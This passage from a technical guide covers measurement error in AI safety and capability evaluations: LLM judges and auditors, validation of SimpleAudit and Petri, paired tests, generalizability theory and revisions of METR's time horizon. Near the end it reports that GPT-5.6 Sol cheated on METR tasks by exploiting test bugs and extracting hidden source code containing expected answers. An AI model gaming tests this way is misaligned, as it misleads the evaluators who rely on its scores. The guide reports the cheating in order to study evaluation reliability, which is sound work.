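| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.64 | 1.27 | 1.71 |

Every row has the same order. GPT-5 nano is harsher than the other two judges on all three systems, so most of its severity cancels out when the systems are compared. It would not cancel out if each system had a different judge. For example, Gemini's score from GPT-5 nano (1.66) is almost the same as Qwen's score from a related model (1.71).

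The table shows a faint sign that GPT-5 nano favours GPT-5. It is harsher than the average of the other judges by about 0.37 on Gemini and 0.29 on Qwen, but by only 0.12 on GPT-5. The smaller gap could also arise because GPT-5 refuses more often, and a refusal automatically scores 0, which leaves judges less to disagree about. The Qwen judge shows no sign of favouring Qwen.

Lee and colleagues conclude that any one of the three judges could reliably replace all three. Their human check covers only these three systems, which are far apart in risk, while the full benchmark has 15 models. For text-to-image generation, three of the open models have average risk ratings of 2.02, 2.02 and 2.05. Judges that agree about GPT-5 and Qwen could easily disagree about those three. The judges did sometimes disagree about which types of task were riskiest, where the differences were smaller.

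A ranking should stay the same under a different judge when the true gaps between models are large compared with the differences in the judges' errors. Changing the judge mainly affects comparisons between models with similar scores. With both judges, the Korea-specific failure rates of Phi-4 and Ministral-3 14B were practically tied, at 33.0% and 32.9%. In the rescoring with Qwen alone, they were 24.0% for Phi-4 and 18.7% for Ministral-3 14B.

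Judges that agree may also all be making the same mistake. If every judge mistakes one model's polite refusals for compliance, that model will rank too low under all of them. Comparing the judges with human annotators can reveal this, but only if the evaluator reports the results for each model. Kim and colleagues found 81.3% agreement between their judges and human annotators over 300 responses, which is about the same as the accuracy in the example where two equally safe models measured 14 points apart.

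### Testing an instrument without labelled answers

Human labels are scarce in many languages and professions, so Gautam and colleagues, who ran the Norwegian comparison of Borealis and Gemma, looked for a way to evaluate a scoring tool without such labels. They set three requirements and tested whether their own tool, SimpleAudit, met them, using eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law.

A safety test must detect a known difference. Qwen3.5 models in three sizes, from 4 billion to 35 billion parameters, were each paired with a version modified to remove its refusals. The two versions have similar abilities, so a working safety test should give the unmodified one a higher score.

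The measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run of the normal model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the two larger local models (35 billion and 122 billion parameters) took turns as judge and auditor, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. Each figure comes from ten runs of each version, which makes 100 pairs, so 0.89 means the normal model scored higher in 89 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.89 figure is 0.71 to 1.00.

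**Its scores must vary mainly with the target system.** Gautam and colleagues ran many combinations of target, auditor and judge, and calculated how much of the variation in scores each accounts for. Their measure is partial eta-squared:

partial η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation).

The share of variation due to each factor, leaving out variation due to the other two, was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Shares calculated this way don't have to add up to 1. The target matters most, as it should, but part of its lead comes from including the altered models, which are very different from the normal ones. Among normal models alone, the target still came first, with 0.86 against 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge, but a different auditor or judge would change the scores considerably.

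A score is reliable only if reruns give similar results. For normal models, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs on a scale of 0 to 100, while the average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. Gautam and colleagues conclude that averaging ten runs brings scores to within about one point.

This overstates the stability, because the nine runs were also part of the ten-run average. The average of nine runs always differs from the ten-run average by a ninth as much as the omitted run does, so a typical deviation of 8.3 points shrinks to 0.9. If runs are independent, the average of ten new ones would typically be nearly 3 points from the long-run average. That is precise enough to support Borealis's 14-point lead at 4 billion parameters, but it leaves less margin for its 6-point lead at 27 billion.

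### Weak judges and strong auditors

Gautam and colleagues then used GPT-5 as a stricter reference judge and counted how often smaller judges missed severe failures. A miss was a conversation that GPT-5 rated critical or high in severity and the smaller judge rated low or passed. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, missed 44% of the severe failures. The two largest local judges missed about 10%. When GPT-5 graded the same conversations again, it missed 4% of those it had first rated severe.

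The smallest judge missed so many because it systematically gave severe failures milder grades. Gautam and colleagues didn't test why, but they assume that a weak model can't reliably grade a stronger one. For example, a small model may not know enough about Norwegian law to see that a confident answer is dangerously wrong. Such a judge can still put the models in the right order, so checking only the ranking would not reveal the problem. If 20% of a model's conversations contained severe failures, this judge would recognise at most about 11% as severe. These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people, so some of the apparent misses may be cases where GPT-5 was too harsh.

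A stronger judge is generally better, but a stronger auditor can make a comparison worse. An auditor that is too weak puts no pressure on the target, and every model passes. With GPT-5 as auditor, the pressure was so great that all the normal models scored in a narrow band near the bottom. Suppose model A fails 10% of ordinary conversations and model B fails 30%. If a very strong auditor raises those rates to 96% and 97%, the difference shrinks from 20 points to 1.

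The AUROC results show the start of this effect. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, replacing the 35-billion-parameter auditor with the 122-billion-parameter one lowered the AUROC for the smallest target from 0.97 to 0.89. The stronger auditor lowered the normal model's scores, bringing them closer to the altered version's scores, which were already near the minimum.

The auditor's influence is also harder to remove than the judge's. A judge that marks every model down by ten points leaves the difference between two models unchanged, but an auditor changes the conversation itself, and its tactics may affect one model more than another. Gautam and colleagues therefore advise matching the auditor to the abilities of the models under test.

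That advice suits a buyer who wants to know how models treat ordinary users. A buyer worried about determined attackers may be right to use the strong auditor's result. If every candidate model gives way under that much pressure, the lack of a difference between them reflects the models' behavior rather than a fault in the test.

### The same requirements applied to Petri

Petri is an auditing tool from Anthropic that holds conversations with a model and scores them on 38 dimensions. Anthropic designed it to discover unexpected behaviour, and says its scores are informative in relative rather than absolute terms. Gautam and colleagues ran it on the same scenarios and checked three of the dimensions against their requirements.

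| Dimension | Separates normal from altered models? | Varies mainly with the target? | Stable across reruns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | Yes (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00) | Yes | Yes |
| Unprompted bizarre behaviour | No (0.39 to 0.83) | Yes | Yes |
| Admirable | Not reported | Not established | Yes |

Scores for bizarre behaviour depended strongly on the target system, but they tracked its size rather than its safety. A tool can therefore respond consistently to real differences between models without measuring what it is meant to measure. For "admirable" scores, the judge accounted for at least as much of the variation as the target did (0.26 against 0.20).

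Stability is the easiest requirement to meet. Thirteen of Petri's 38 dimensions never registered anything in these conversations, so their scores were perfectly stable but uninformative. Only ten changed clearly when refusals were removed. Anyone using Petri for comparisons has to choose a dimension before seeing the results, just as they would have to choose the weights in an overall score beforehand.

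### What passing does not prove

A program that counted refusals could probably pass all three tests. It would separate normal models from those without refusals, and its counts would depend on the target and be fairly stable. It would also give the best score to a model that refused every request, including harmless ones. Passing therefore shows that a tool responds to one kind of safety difference when that difference is very large. The products a buyer is choosing between will usually be much closer in safety, and may differ in the accuracy of their advice rather than their willingness to refuse.

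Gautam and colleagues say that their requirements don't establish construct validity, and that local experts still have to decide whether the scenarios represent the risk. They used only one set of eight scenarios for the validation, so we can't tell from the results how much the scores would change with a different set. The next steps they name are comparison with human judgement and trials on deliberately bad scoring tools.

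The validation also can't be used to check whether the judge treats model families differently, because every target in it was a Qwen model. This matters for the experiment in which Qwen3.5 9B far outscored Gemma 3 27B on English scenarios, because the judge there was also a Qwen model. Favouritism alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since the same judge scored the two models about equally on the Norwegian scenarios. Checking whether it explains part of the gap would require human labels for a sample of each model's conversations.

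## Statistical uncertainty in comparisons between models

Even with a perfect judge, a small gap between two models could be due to chance. Suppose model A passes 455 of 500 test items (91%) and model B passes 445 (89%). If each model answers its own random sample of items, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√[(0.91 × 0.09 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 500] ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

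Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.7 points. A's lead of 2 points therefore has a confidence interval from −1.7 to 5.7, which includes zero.

The 3.7-point margin is smaller than the gap an evaluator can expect to detect. If the true gap were exactly 3.7 points, the measured gap would fall below the margin by chance about half the time. Gringras calculated that a study with 500 cases per group and a baseline of 90% has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 points.

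### Comparing answers item by item

Usually both models answer the same items, and some items are hard for both. The evaluator can then compare the models item by item.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 440 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 40 |

Only the 20 items on which the models disagree affect the difference. If A alone passes b items and B alone passes c, the difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

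√{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}.

With b = 15 and c = 5, the standard error is 0.9 points and the margin is 1.7. The interval now runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points and excludes zero, although neither model's score has changed. If the models' failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 90 items instead of 20, and the margin would be 3.7 points again.

Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for a paired comparison. Here A's interval runs from 88.5% to 93.5% and B's from 86.3% to 91.7%. They overlap a lot, but the paired comparison still favours A.

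The 0.8-point loss of safety under the ReAct scaffold shows the same effect in real data. Treating the scores with and without ReAct as independent samples gives an interval from −1.7 to +0.2. Gringras instead used a bootstrap that repeatedly redraws cases at random and keeps all the responses to each case together, which gives an interval from −1.2 to −0.2. Readers can't calculate this from published percentages, so evaluators need to release the result for each item.

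### Related items and repeated runs

These formulas assume that the items are unrelated. Many tests contain groups of similar items, such as ten wordings of one scenario, and a model that mishandles one wording will often mishandle the others. For groups of m items, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 500 items are 50 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the difference between A and B has a correlation of 0.3 within a scenario, the factor is 3.7. The 500 items are then worth about 135 unrelated ones. The paired margin rises from 1.7 to 3.4 points, and A's lead is no longer significant. A bootstrap that redraws whole scenarios accounts for this without a separate estimate of ρ.

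In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They found that some items remained correlated even after accounting for the abilities the items were supposed to measure. Many of the models were modified copies of a few originals, so counting each copy as an independent model exaggerates the precision of any conclusion about models in general.

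Rerunning an item also adds less information than running a new one. Suppose a model always passes 400 of the 500 items and has a 50% chance of passing each of the other 100, so it passes 90% on average. The table gives the 95% margin of error on its score, in percentage points.

| Population of interest | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 500 items | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
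| All similar items | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Rerunning a model on the same test removes uncertainty about how it behaves on those items, but not the uncertainty that comes from which items the test contains. An evaluator who treated ten runs of a 500-item test as 5,000 separate items would report a margin of error of 0.8 points for the wider population of items, less than half the true margin.

The two rows correspond to the two kinds of accuracy that Keller and colleagues distinguish. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their guidance, explains that the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the results divided by √n) is valid for the wider population but too large for a fixed benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on similar questions in general.

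The guidance also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. A simple version is

log[p / (1 − p)] = ability − difficulty,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. On results from 22 language models, this approach gave similar estimates of accuracy in the wider population but narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

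The same method separates variation between questions from inconsistency across repeated runs of the same question. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question more consistently on word problems about tables than on logic problems, but their scores varied more between questions. An evaluator who wants more precision would therefore gain more from adding new questions on the table task and from rerunning existing ones on the logic task.

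### Small tests

The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable when there are very few items or failures. If a model passes all 20 items of a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the true pass rate were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100%.

For a small paired comparison, an evaluator can use the exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each item the two models disagree on as a fair coin toss. Suppose that on a 30-item test, model A alone passes five items and model B alone passes none. A's pass rate is 17 percentage points higher, but five fair coin tosses would all land the same way with probability 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. With six disagreements, all favouring A, the probability would be 0.031, which is significant.

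Anand (2026, *Ask Which, Not How Good*) considers the multiplier of 1.96 adequate for averages of graded scores with about 20 or more items. For fewer items, Anand recommends the larger multiplier from the t distribution, which is 2.26 for ten paired differences.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Two models may differ in safety even when a test finds no significant difference, because the test may have been too small to detect one. To claim equivalence, an evaluator must first choose a margin Δ, below which a difference would not matter. The evaluator then tests whether the data rule out a true difference of −Δ or lower, and also one of +Δ or higher. These two one-sided tests both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

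Gringras chose the scaffold study's 2-point margin as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. The results include all four possible outcomes.

| Comparison with direct access | Effect (points) | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, all benchmarks | −0.8 | −1.19 to −0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| ReAct, BBQ | −0.21 | −0.72 to +0.31 | No | Yes |
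| Multi-agent, TruthfulQA | +4.13 | +3.20 to +5.12 | Yes | No |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | +0.24 | −1.54 to +2.07 | No | No |

The overall effect of ReAct is both statistically significant and practically equivalent to zero. Its interval excludes zero, so there was probably a small loss, but it also excludes a loss of 2 points or more. The estimated effect of map-reduce on sycophancy is even closer to zero, but its wider interval includes a gain of slightly more than 2 points, so the data do not support calling the result "no effect".

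Whether a difference is small enough to count as equivalence depends on the margin. With a margin of 1 point, the overall effect of ReAct would not meet the criterion, because its interval extends to −1.19. A fixed margin also allows a larger relative increase in failures when the baseline failure rate is low. For example, a drop from 98% to 96% is only 2 points, but it doubles the failure rate from 2% to 4%.

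An average can pass an equivalence test even when one of its parts changes a lot. ReAct lowered the score on the refusal tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, by 5.2 points, but the overall effect was small because the other three benchmarks hardly changed.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. Suppose two models each have a true pass rate of 90%. With independent samples, each model must answer about 3,900 items for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 2 percentage points. If both answer the same items and disagree on 4% of them, about 860 items are enough.

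### Separating the sources of variation

Scores also vary with the judge. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, divides the variation in scores among all such sources. The evaluator has several judges score several systems on the same items, more than once. Anand represents each score as a sum of effects:

score = mean + system + item + judge + system×item + system×judge + item×judge + system×item×judge + rerun.

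Each effect has a variance, σ², which measures how much it changes scores. The item, judge and item×judge effects cancel when every system faces the same items and judges, because a hard item or a strict judge lowers every system's score equally. The remaining variances are:

- σ²ₛ, real differences between systems, which the evaluator wants to measure;
- σ²ₛᵢ, differences in which items each system finds hard;
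- σ²ₛⱼ, differences in which systems each judge favours;
- σ²ₛᵢⱼ, a judge's tendency to favour a system on a particular item;
- σ²ₑ, changes from one run to the next.

With nᵢ items, nⱼ judges and nᵣ runs, the relative error variance is

σ²_δ = σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ).

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems:

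Eρ² = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²_δ).

The smallest detectable difference between two systems is

1.96 × √(2σ²_δ).

The 2 accounts for error in both systems' scores. "Detectable" is slightly too strong, because a true difference of exactly this size would reach significance only half the time. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large.

### Why more items stop helping

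Anand had nine language models score answers to MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). MT-Bench is not a safety test, but the formulas apply to any test with judges.

The published results give σ²ₛ = 0.044, σ²ₛᵢ = 0.286 and σ²ₛᵢⱼ = 0.267, and imply σ²ₛⱼ ≈ 0.029 and σ²ₑ ≈ 0.10. For 30 items, one judge and one run, the error variance is

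0.286/30 + 0.029 + 0.267/30 + 0.10/30 ≈ 0.051.

The coefficient is then 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.051) ≈ 0.46, and the smallest detectable difference is 0.63 points. The table shows the same calculation for other designs, each with a single run.

| Items | Judges | Error variance | Generalizability coefficient | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
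| 1,000 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.029 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.018 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.008 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

With one judge, going from 80 items to 1,000 barely reduces the smallest detectable difference, because more items don't reduce the variance from the judge's preference for certain systems. That variance contributes σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ to the error, which shrinks as the number of judges, nⱼ, grows. Having five judges score the same 200 items takes 1,000 verdicts per system, as many as having one judge score 1,000 items, but it can detect a difference half as large.

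An evaluator who ignores the choice of judge will report intervals that are too narrow, and adding items makes the problem worse. With 30 items, counting only the variation that shrinks as items are added gives a margin of 0.41 points, but the true margin is 0.63. With 1,000 items, the same method gives 0.07, but the true margin is 0.48.

These figures depend on which judges are eligible. Anand's nine judges included a weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge from a different provider. With only the six current judges, the highest possible coefficient for a single judge on MT-Bench rises from 0.60 to 0.80. If the evaluator only wants to know how one particular judge would rank the systems, that judge's preferences don't count as error.

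Better instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, raised the limit for a single judge to 0.99, though this test had only 11 systems. Comparing answers in pairs also introduced a new bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators should present each pair in both orders.

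Reruns can mislead if the software reuses saved answers. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of repeated judgements were stored copies of earlier ones, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

The coefficient also depends on which systems are in the study. If the systems were closer in quality, so that σ²ₛ fell from 0.044 to 0.011, the coefficient for 30 items and one judge would fall from 0.46 to 0.18. The smallest detectable difference would still be 0.63, because its formula doesn't contain σ²ₛ. Anand therefore prefers the smallest detectable difference as the main figure. In 17 published papers that claimed an improvement on MT-Bench, the median gain was 0.17 points on this scale, and every gain was smaller than the 0.54 points detectable with the benchmark's 80 questions and one judge. Some of those gains may be real, but the benchmark with one judge is too imprecise to confirm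 them.

The judges can be wrong even when the coefficient is high. On a set of article summaries, increasing from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation with a ranking by three human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### How much judges matter in AILuminate

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied a similar analysis to the AILuminate safety benchmark. Three judges scored responses from four models to 36 demonstration prompts. Messing dropped three responses, leaving 141.

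Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average safety score. Disagreements over particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the judges reacted to prompt wording added 12.4%. The judges rated about 94% of responses safe, and most of their disagreement concerned the borderline 6%.

These shares describe the uncertainty in the average, not the variation between individual verdicts. Rerun noise is large for a single verdict but almost disappears in the average. Messing projects that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight reruns would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost.

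The 43.8% figure mainly matters for absolute scores, such as when an evaluator checks a model against the 0.1% violation-rate limit for an Excellent grade. When the same panel compares two models, most of each judge's general strictness cancels out. Messing's analysis treats each response as a separate item, so the 16.7% includes any tendency of a judge to favour one model, and the analysis doesn't estimate that tendency separately.

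Three judges are too few to show how much judges in general differ. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the combined share of the three judge-related sources ranged from 68% to 83%, compared with 73% for the full panel.

### A coefficient from five models

Gringras used generalizability theory to study a safety score averaged over four benchmarks and four scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient measures how well the differences between models would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. The estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

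The interval is so wide because the analysis includes only five models. Gringras calculated it by repeatedly drawing five models at random from those five, with replacement. A typical draw contains only three or four different models, so the interval is itself rough. The estimate also depends on which data are included. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model, and it was 0 before Gringras excluded faulty records.

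Anyone basing a release decision on this average score therefore has no good evidence that other benchmarks would rank models the same way. But the study doesn't show that the score is unreliable, because the data are also compatible with a coefficient of 0.8. It would also be wrong to cite 0.251 as the reliability of safety benchmarks in general.

The published estimates imply that the smallest detectable difference between two models' averages is about 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had a safe rate of 80.5% over all its responses, 10 points higher than the next of the five models. That lead is real for these benchmarks and scaffolds, but it may not extend to others.

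Most of the error came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and badly on another. A buyer who cares about exactly these four benchmarks can use those differences by comparing the models on each one. For a general score, Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to 0.51. Narrowing the interval would require more models.

### Repeating the analysis with different choices

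Confidence intervals don't account for the analyst's choices, such as whether to exclude a model that often gives unreadable answers. A specification curve shows the results of the analysis under every combination of a set of defensible choices.

Gringras's main curve varies three choices:

- the benchmarks (all, all except sycophancy, or all except XSTest and OR-Bench);
- the models (all, all except Opus, or all except DeepSeek);
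- unreadable answers (counted as unsafe or left out).

The loss of safety under map-reduce was significant in all 18 specifications (3 × 3 × 2). The effect of ReAct is less robust, since it shrank from −0.8 to −0.5 points and was no longer significant in a separate check without Opus.

A second, exploratory curve varies nine choices over five models, giving 384 specifications. In 74.2% of them, the multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety, whereas the main analysis found a small but significant decline. An analyst who reported only one specification could have claimed either an improvement or a decline.

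The curves also depend on correct standard errors. In the first version of the main curve, the standard errors didn't account for every scaffold having answered the same cases. Correcting this didn't change the estimates, but 13 of the 54 comparisons (18 for each of three scaffolds) became significant and none lost significance.

All the specifications use the same data, so 18 significant results are not 18 independent confirmations. The 74.2% is also not the probability that the multi-agent scaffold helps, because it depends on which choices the analyst includes and counts a weak specification as much as a good one. Gringras listed 29 choices in advance, but the curves vary only some of them. An error outside the varied choices may also not show up in a curve, as happened with the scoring bug that counted the pronoun "I" as an answer.

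## Comparing model versions and test versions over time

Suppose a developer's new model answers 78% of the items on a safety test safely, and last year's model answered 84% safely. The new model may be less safe, but the evaluator may also have replaced some items, switched to a stricter judge or moved the test to new software since last year, and any of these changes could account for the 6-point drop.

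### Seven reasons a score can change

At least seven factors besides chance can change a score between releases. To isolate the effect of one, an evaluator changes only that factor.

| Possible cause | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The model | Run both models on the same items, with the same judge, scaffold and safeguards |
| The items | Run the old model on the new items |
| The judge | Rescore the old transcripts with the new judge |
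| The scaffold | Run the old model on the old items in the new software |
| The safeguards | Test each model with the safeguards on and with them off |
| Leakage of test items into training | Compare scores on published items and on unpublished ones of the same kind, for models trained before and after publication |
| A ceiling in the test | Add harder items and see whether the gap between the models widens |

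Rescoring is usually the easiest check because it needs only saved transcripts. It doesn't work for a change of auditor, since a different auditor would have had different conversations with the model. A new judge may also affect the two models differently. If the new judge is stricter only about long answers, and only the new model writes long answers, rescoring the old model's transcripts will show almost no effect, and the evaluator will wrongly attribute the drop in scores to the new model. Scoring both models' transcripts with both judges would show that the judge is responsible.

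Most of the other checks need the old model, which the developer may have withdrawn, so an evaluator who plans to change a test should run the old and new versions of the test side by side while the old model is still available.

The check for leakage needs an older model as a control, because the new items may be harder than the published ones. Suppose a model trained before a test's publication scores 80% on the published items and 70% on new ones, while a model trained after it scores 95% and 75%. The older model's 10-point drop can't come from leakage, so the new items must be harder. The newer model drops 20 points, and the extra 10 suggest it had seen some of the published items.

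### Ceilings and fresh items

When two versions both score near a test's ceiling, the test can hide a large difference between them. Suppose model B's odds of passing any item are three times model A's. On an item that A passes half the time (odds of 1 to 1), B passes 75% of the time (3 to 1). On an item that A passes 99% of the time, B passes 99.7% of the time. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to less than one, even though the models are the same in both cases.

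*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared fixed safety tests with newly generated prompts based on documented AI incidents. On the new prompts, the safety score of Google's Gemma 3 models fell from 93.8% for the smallest version to 85.5% for the largest. On the fixed tests, where most models score close to 100%, the gap was only 1.1 points, so a developer who relied on them would have missed most of the decline.

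The procedure for choosing the new prompts favours those on which models disagree, which tends to widen the gaps, so the 8.3-point gap is not an estimate for harmful prompts in general. This selection helps detect a difference between versions, but it exaggerates how often users would notice one.

New items can also change how models rank because the old test measured something else. Deniz and colleagues, who studied 24 models and four kinds of test, found almost no agreement between the fixed and fresh safety rankings (Kendall's τ of −0.016). The fixed ranking averaged nine tests, seven of which measured whether models refuse harmful prompts and two of which looked for harmful language in their output. When the fixed ranking used only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670. They warn that disagreement between rankings does not by itself show whether the models or the benchmark caused it.

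### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a well-documented example of a measure that has changed along with the models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the agent works. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

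The horizon measures capability, so it can't show whether a model would do harm. Evaluators use it as evidence about risks from autonomous AI because an agent that can complete long technical projects could, for example, speed up AI research or carry out a cyberattack with little human help.

METR fits a curve to each model's results. For a task that takes a person time t, the chance of success is

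P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is one half. The 80% time horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β).

If the 50% horizon h is 4 hours, the 80% horizon is 1 hour when β = 1 and 15 minutes when β = 0.5. Two versions of a model can therefore have the same 50% horizon but differ greatly in reliability.

### A new task suite

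METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

The measured 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose 11% with the new suite, from 289 to 320 minutes. The model had not changed, but the tasks had, and METR had replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

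To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran the old tasks in the new software. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 270 minutes in that run, so the new software appears to have lowered its horizon by 19 minutes and the new tasks appear to have raised it by 50. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty in the original value, which had a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. The interval for the new value is narrower, from 170 to 729 minutes, because the new suite has more long tasks.

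Three older models took all four combinations of tasks and software. The table gives their horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For OpenAI's o3, changing the software lowered the horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks but raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. An evaluator who had tested only the old tasks would have expected the new software to lower o3's horizon on the new tasks too. METR concludes that most of the revisions come from changes to the tasks and random variation between runs, and relatively little from the software.

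The revisions were much larger for some models than for others. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. Dividing Opus 4.5's new value by GPT-5's old value would give 2.3, which does not match the ratio on either suite.

Because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, progress also looked faster, with the estimated doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and acknowledges that this slightly changes what it is estimating. The shorter doubling time therefore shows that the measured rate of progress depends on which tasks an evaluator chooses, and is not evidence that AI progress sped up in January.

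METR re-estimated the values for only 14 of the 33 models in the original series. Of the rest, some were no longer available, others needed substantial changes to the software, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. METR tested o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks just before OpenAI withdrew the two models, but only in the old software. The trend line still uses the old values for models from before 2023.

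### A correction to the formula

The next revision changed how the curves were fitted and involved no new tests. METR (2026) explains in a March analysis that its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A leading model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite, where there is little data. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty on 3 March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

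The 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates this correction, so it isn't directly comparable with values METR calculated afterwards, such as 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who has kept the data can easily check for this kind of change by recalculating every model's value with the same formula.

Other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and METR found that with the usual curve, a model's 50% horizon can fall when the model improves. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, which flattens its curve. When METR replaced all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A new version that differed from the old one only in making fewer careless mistakes could therefore appear less capable on the 50% horizon but more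 capable on the 80% horizon.

METR also checked for leakage by leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. This changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Leakage could explain the drop, though Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

The public tasks also differ from the private ones. They include all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that mostly involve optimisation. Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation in general, and it had a 100% success rate on one of these tasks, on which Opus 4.5 never succeeded. Testing the models on new private optimisation tasks would be a better way to check for leakage than removing the public ones.

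Errors in the human times may affect individual horizons more than comparisons between them. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between one third and three times a task's true length. Adjusting for this noise could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers the adjustment very uncertain.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. The ratios would change if the errors grew with task length, for example because METR had hired stronger experts for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test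 for that without more data from METR.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) reported three 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of attempts. METR counted cheating differently for each horizon. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

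| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

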